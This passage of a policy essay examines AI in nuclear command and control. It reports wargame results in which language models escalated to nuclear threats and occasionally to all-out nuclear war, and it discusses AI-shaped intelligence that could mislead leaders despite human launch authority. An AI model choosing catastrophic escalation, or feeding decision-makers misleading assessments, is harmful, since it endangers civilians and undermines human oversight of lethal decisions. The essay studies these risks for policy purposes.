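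| Model | Passed the tactical-use threshold | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Gemini's one case was a deliberate choice, while both of GPT-5.2's came from the accident rule, which pushed choices that were already extreme to the top of the escalation ladder. The columns record the highest level each side reached, so the first may include sides that made a strategic threat without first using tactical weapons. AI Frontiers writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but in Payne's results 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts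 and posturing.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of the games with a deadline, and it passed the tactical threshold in all of the games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

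The games are weak evidence of what a president would do. The models had no cities to lose, no advisers to restrain them and no voters. Their instructions gave them leadership personalities, one of them described as unpredictable, and every game produced a winner, which may have rewarded aggression. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they could behave better or worse. The three also differed too much from one another to support general claims about how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis.

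Payne thinks such simulations could help planners think through an adversary's response, provided they first check the models against known patterns of human reasoning. The models predicted each other's moves fairly well in open-ended games, but their worst errors came under deadline pressure. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 escalated to a full strategic threat and won.

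## Is human control of the launch decision enough?

The principle that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima would stop either country from letting a model like those in Payne's games order a nuclear strike, but a president could still act on the model's forecast of the enemy's next move. The main objection to the principle is that AI may shape the information a leader relies on well before anyone considers launching, so the leader can keep the final say and still make a terrible mistake because of AI.

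### From the sensors to the president

The premise about information is hard to dispute. Jack Shanahan, the retired general whose warning the Arms Control Association published in September 2025, points out that US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. The president decides using plans and assessments of events that other people produce. With days or weeks to decide, a leader can question those people and talk to the other side, but a policy of launching on warning, before enemy missiles land, may leave only minutes.

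In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin imagines an extreme case of this dependence, in which software does everything from processing satellite data to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is technically still in the loop because the leader decides, but the leader has nothing else to go on. Lin also argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have misread an incident in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer. A realistic tape contains the readings that a real attack would produce. Lin may be too pessimistic about the 1979 case, because American officers ruled out an attack by checking directly with the warning sites, and software with its own connection to those sites might have done the same.

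There is less public evidence that AI already shapes what leaders see. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Yet he also quotes the head of Strategic Command telling the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and he considers indirect use almost certain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into the wider nuclear enterprise. An image-recognition program might mislabel a truck as a missile launcher, an analyst might use a language model to summarise the week's sightings, and the summary might reach nuclear planners with no sign that AI was involved. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described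 AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. Governments disclose so little about specific systems that outsiders mostly have to infer AI's role there from how armed forces use it in conventional war.

The conclusion follows, but it was true long before AI, since bad information could have misled a president in 1979 too. The objection therefore depends on AI making matters worse, and Shanahan concedes that some of its effects might not differ much from those of older technology. His best reason for expecting a difference is that leaders may not know AI shaped what they are reading, so they can't allow for its typical mistakes. He wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That would take little effort, but a president will learn very little from the label once nearly every assessment carries one.

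Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, go further and argue for judging the whole system by how likely it is to cause an accidental launch, whether or not a person is involved. They borrow this approach from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of less than one large accidental release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

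Analysts would estimate that risk by tracing each way an error could lead to a launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces false threat data once every ten years. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 of these errors, human operators miss 1 in 10 of the rest, and a leader launches in response to 1 in 100 of the alarms that remain. Multiplying these gives one mistaken launch in a million years, which is ten times the proposed limit. If the operators come to trust the software and miss half the errors that reach them instead of a tenth, the risk becomes five times higher, even though a human still makes the launch decision.

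The arithmetic illustrates the objection well, but the method is weakest on human decisions and deliberate deception, which matter most here. Reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable record of presidents facing false alarms. And unlike a faulty valve, an adversary who feeds in false data will choose the worst moment. Saltini and Pan admit that the technique struggles with human and organisational factors and that the risk may be impossible to quantify. They say that even this would reveal that promises of human control are inadequate, but it would show only that nobody knows how safe such promises make us.

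### The case for a narrow promise

Defenders of the Lima principle can reply that its narrowness is useful because rivals can accept it. The document from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). China declined to endorse that document, but two months later it accepted the Lima principle, which covers only the decision itself. Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI had similarly broad wording, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Both cases fit the defenders' reply, though neither proves that the nuclear wording was the obstacle.

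Other states have since made similar statements. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Russia said in a report that year that human judgement plays "a decisive role". The Arms Control Association counts seven nuclear-armed states that have made such statements, and lists none from Israel or North Korea. States find it harder to agree on more demanding wording. Lin prefers "meaningful human control" because it directs attention to what the person does. Russia has opposed using that phrase in international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define it.

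Zena Assaad describes the same difficulty in Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*, on the REAIM summit of February 2026. The summit's document set out more specific measures than its predecessors, including on testing, but only 39 states endorsed it, compared with more than 60 in 2024. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them. No government explained its decision, but Assaad thinks the absences "cannot be decoupled" from the move to specific measures.

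Saltini and Pan write that promises to keep humans in control of the launch decision offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the risk of accidental launch below a set limit. They give no example of a government that relaxed its safeguards because it had made such a promise. The promise also addresses a real danger, since a few strategists do want automated retaliation, but that danger is less likely than a misinformed president.

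### Human review in Gaza

Just Security's most relevant evidence comes from conventional war. *Unhuman Killings*, a December 2023 article, argues that Israel's use of AI to generate targets in Gaza made human review look "increasingly perfunctory". A former head of the Israeli military said a system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts used to produce 50 a year. In the first 27 days of the war that began in October 2023, the military completed more than 12,000 targets, or roughly 440 a day. Tal Mimran, who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said such acceleration limits the judgement reviewers can exercise.

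The article doesn't establish how long reviewers spent on each target or how often the software was wrong, and it lists both among the questions Israel should answer. It also gives other possible reasons for the high civilian death toll, including looser targeting rules and unguided bombs. It is reasonable to infer from the pace of 440 targets a day that reviewers could not keep up, but this is still an inference.

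A president would not face the same problem, because he or she would not have to approve hundreds of nuclear strikes a day. People who understand the consequences of a mistake would give a single launch order their full attention. Most leaders would also be looking hard for a reason not to launch, whereas the Israeli military took pride in its speed. The comparison fits people earlier in the process much better, such as warning crews and intelligence analysts. They sort large numbers of mostly routine signals, sometimes in a hurry, and the president's briefing depends on their work.

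The Israeli military had kept no records of the targets its analysts rejected, so the software's training data had no examples of mistaken targets. Nuclear warning systems have the opposite problem, because they have decades of harmless launches and false alarms to learn from but no real nuclear missile attack.

The Just Security article recommends using the time that AI saves to add pauses and check targets more carefully. Targeting staff can often wait, but a president can't if the plan is to launch before enemy missiles arrive. Applying this advice to nuclear weapons would first require changing that plan.

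### What US law requires

The most direct American statute is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statute names three areas: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. The Center, an advocacy group, describes this as a direction to keep nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, but the quoted text doesn't contain that phrase.

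AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress". That title and the word "should" make the section a statement of policy more than an enforceable ban. The section also doesn't explicitly cover the information a president uses to decide, so the objection to the Lima principle applies to the statute too.

For a while, the stricter rule in Biden's October 2024 framework covered that gap, and agencies could not get waivers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, so the rule apparently no longer binds agencies. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable and keeps commanders accountable. It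 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it orders might. The broad policy survives as a public promise the administration made a month before the new memorandum, to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association.

Congress may add a firmer rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate committee had passed the Senate version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense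 Authorization*. The Senate's nuclear clause would make the narrow promise binding law but would not limit what software may tell a president.

Just Security appears to have published no analysis of section 1638. The closest is *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, its October 2024 collection of expert reactions to Biden's memorandum. Brianna Rosen criticised the memorandum's waivers for letting intelligence agencies assess themselves, a complaint that doesn't apply to the nuclear rule, which allowed no waivers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, wrote that the memorandum didn't require agencies to report to Congress and seemed to provide for no outside oversight, a point that does apply to the nuclear rule. Trump rescinded the memorandum after 19 months, although Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, had written that it "can't be easily changed".

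### Four remedies

The main proposals for going beyond the principle would prevent different things, and most are easier to check at home than from abroad.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement on human control | A state handing the launch decision to a machine | Published doctrine and ordinary intelligence gathering |
| Technical firebreaks | AI taking an escalatory action without a person's approval | Tests by the state's own engineers |
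| Fail-safe reviews | Hidden weaknesses, including AI in unexpected places | Independent reviewers with security clearance |
| Limits by type of use | Particular high-risk uses, such as judging an enemy's intent | Audits of purchases and software at home |

Daryl Kimball argues for the first two in the Arms Control Association's September 2026 editorial. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unless they define "effective", a binding agreement would repeat the Lima sentence with legal force. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

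Kimball's firebreaks are automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. For example, one might stop software that selects conventional targets from attacking anything on a list of nuclear-related sites. Lin describes an AI with authority to attack satellites that destroys some supporting both conventional and nuclear forces, which their owner sees as a strategic threat. A firebreak could help here by requiring a person to approve the attack first. It could not correct a misleading intelligence assessment, because it applies only to actions.

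Fail-safe reviews are better suited to that problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent, periodic reviews meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. They could trace where AI affects the information a president receives, including through conventional systems, as Shanahan recommends. The reviewers would need rare expertise, since the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. They would also need time, and Assaad warns that rushing military procurement to keep up with AI removes chances to question a system before it enters service.

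Limits by type of use could come from a government's own rules or from Congress, as with Gillibrand's proposal. Lin's six criteria for lower-risk uses could help define those limits. Lin says a use makes more sense the more criteria it meets, but counting criteria could mislead, because a tool might meet four and still fail on the size of the stakes. The criteria can also conflict with a flat ban. Lin considers it less risky to choose targets in advance than in real time, because people can review the results at leisure, but a ban on AI in nuclear targeting could forbid both.

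### Would verification defeat an agreement?

Lin doubts that states will reach acceptable international limits. He is mainly concerned with AI that helps one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, which neither would give up unless the other did too. Under earlier arms control agreements, states could use satellites to watch the construction of submarines and silos, but AI work happens indoors, and civilian demand drives most of it. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should not rely on one to protect their forces.

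Advocates of agreements mostly respond by proposing more modest first steps. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose that states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, clarify which actions need human oversight, and set easily achievable near-term goals. Such talks can begin without inspections, though the proposal doesn't refute Lin. Saltini and Pan agree with him that specific prohibitions are very hard to verify, and consider shared safety targets more practical. But these targets are also very hard to verify, because Beijing could not check an American estimate of launch risk without the secret details behind it.

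A stronger answer is that some promises need little verification because each side has its own reasons to keep them. Lin's argument is strong for AI that tracks submarines, since adopting it secretly could bring a military advantage. But secretly letting a computer launch nuclear weapons would mostly endanger the country that did it. A government might give a computer that power to make a threat more believable, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, but the threat works only if the other side knows about it. Even so, an unverified promise may not calm a nervous rival, and Shanahan warns that the mere perception of AI moving into nuclear command could be destabilising.

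States could also limit things that rivals can verify by satellite, such as missile silos. Lin observes that a country without silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on scrapping them. Removing silos would give leaders more time to decide, whatever software they used. China, however, has been building new silos in its deserts.
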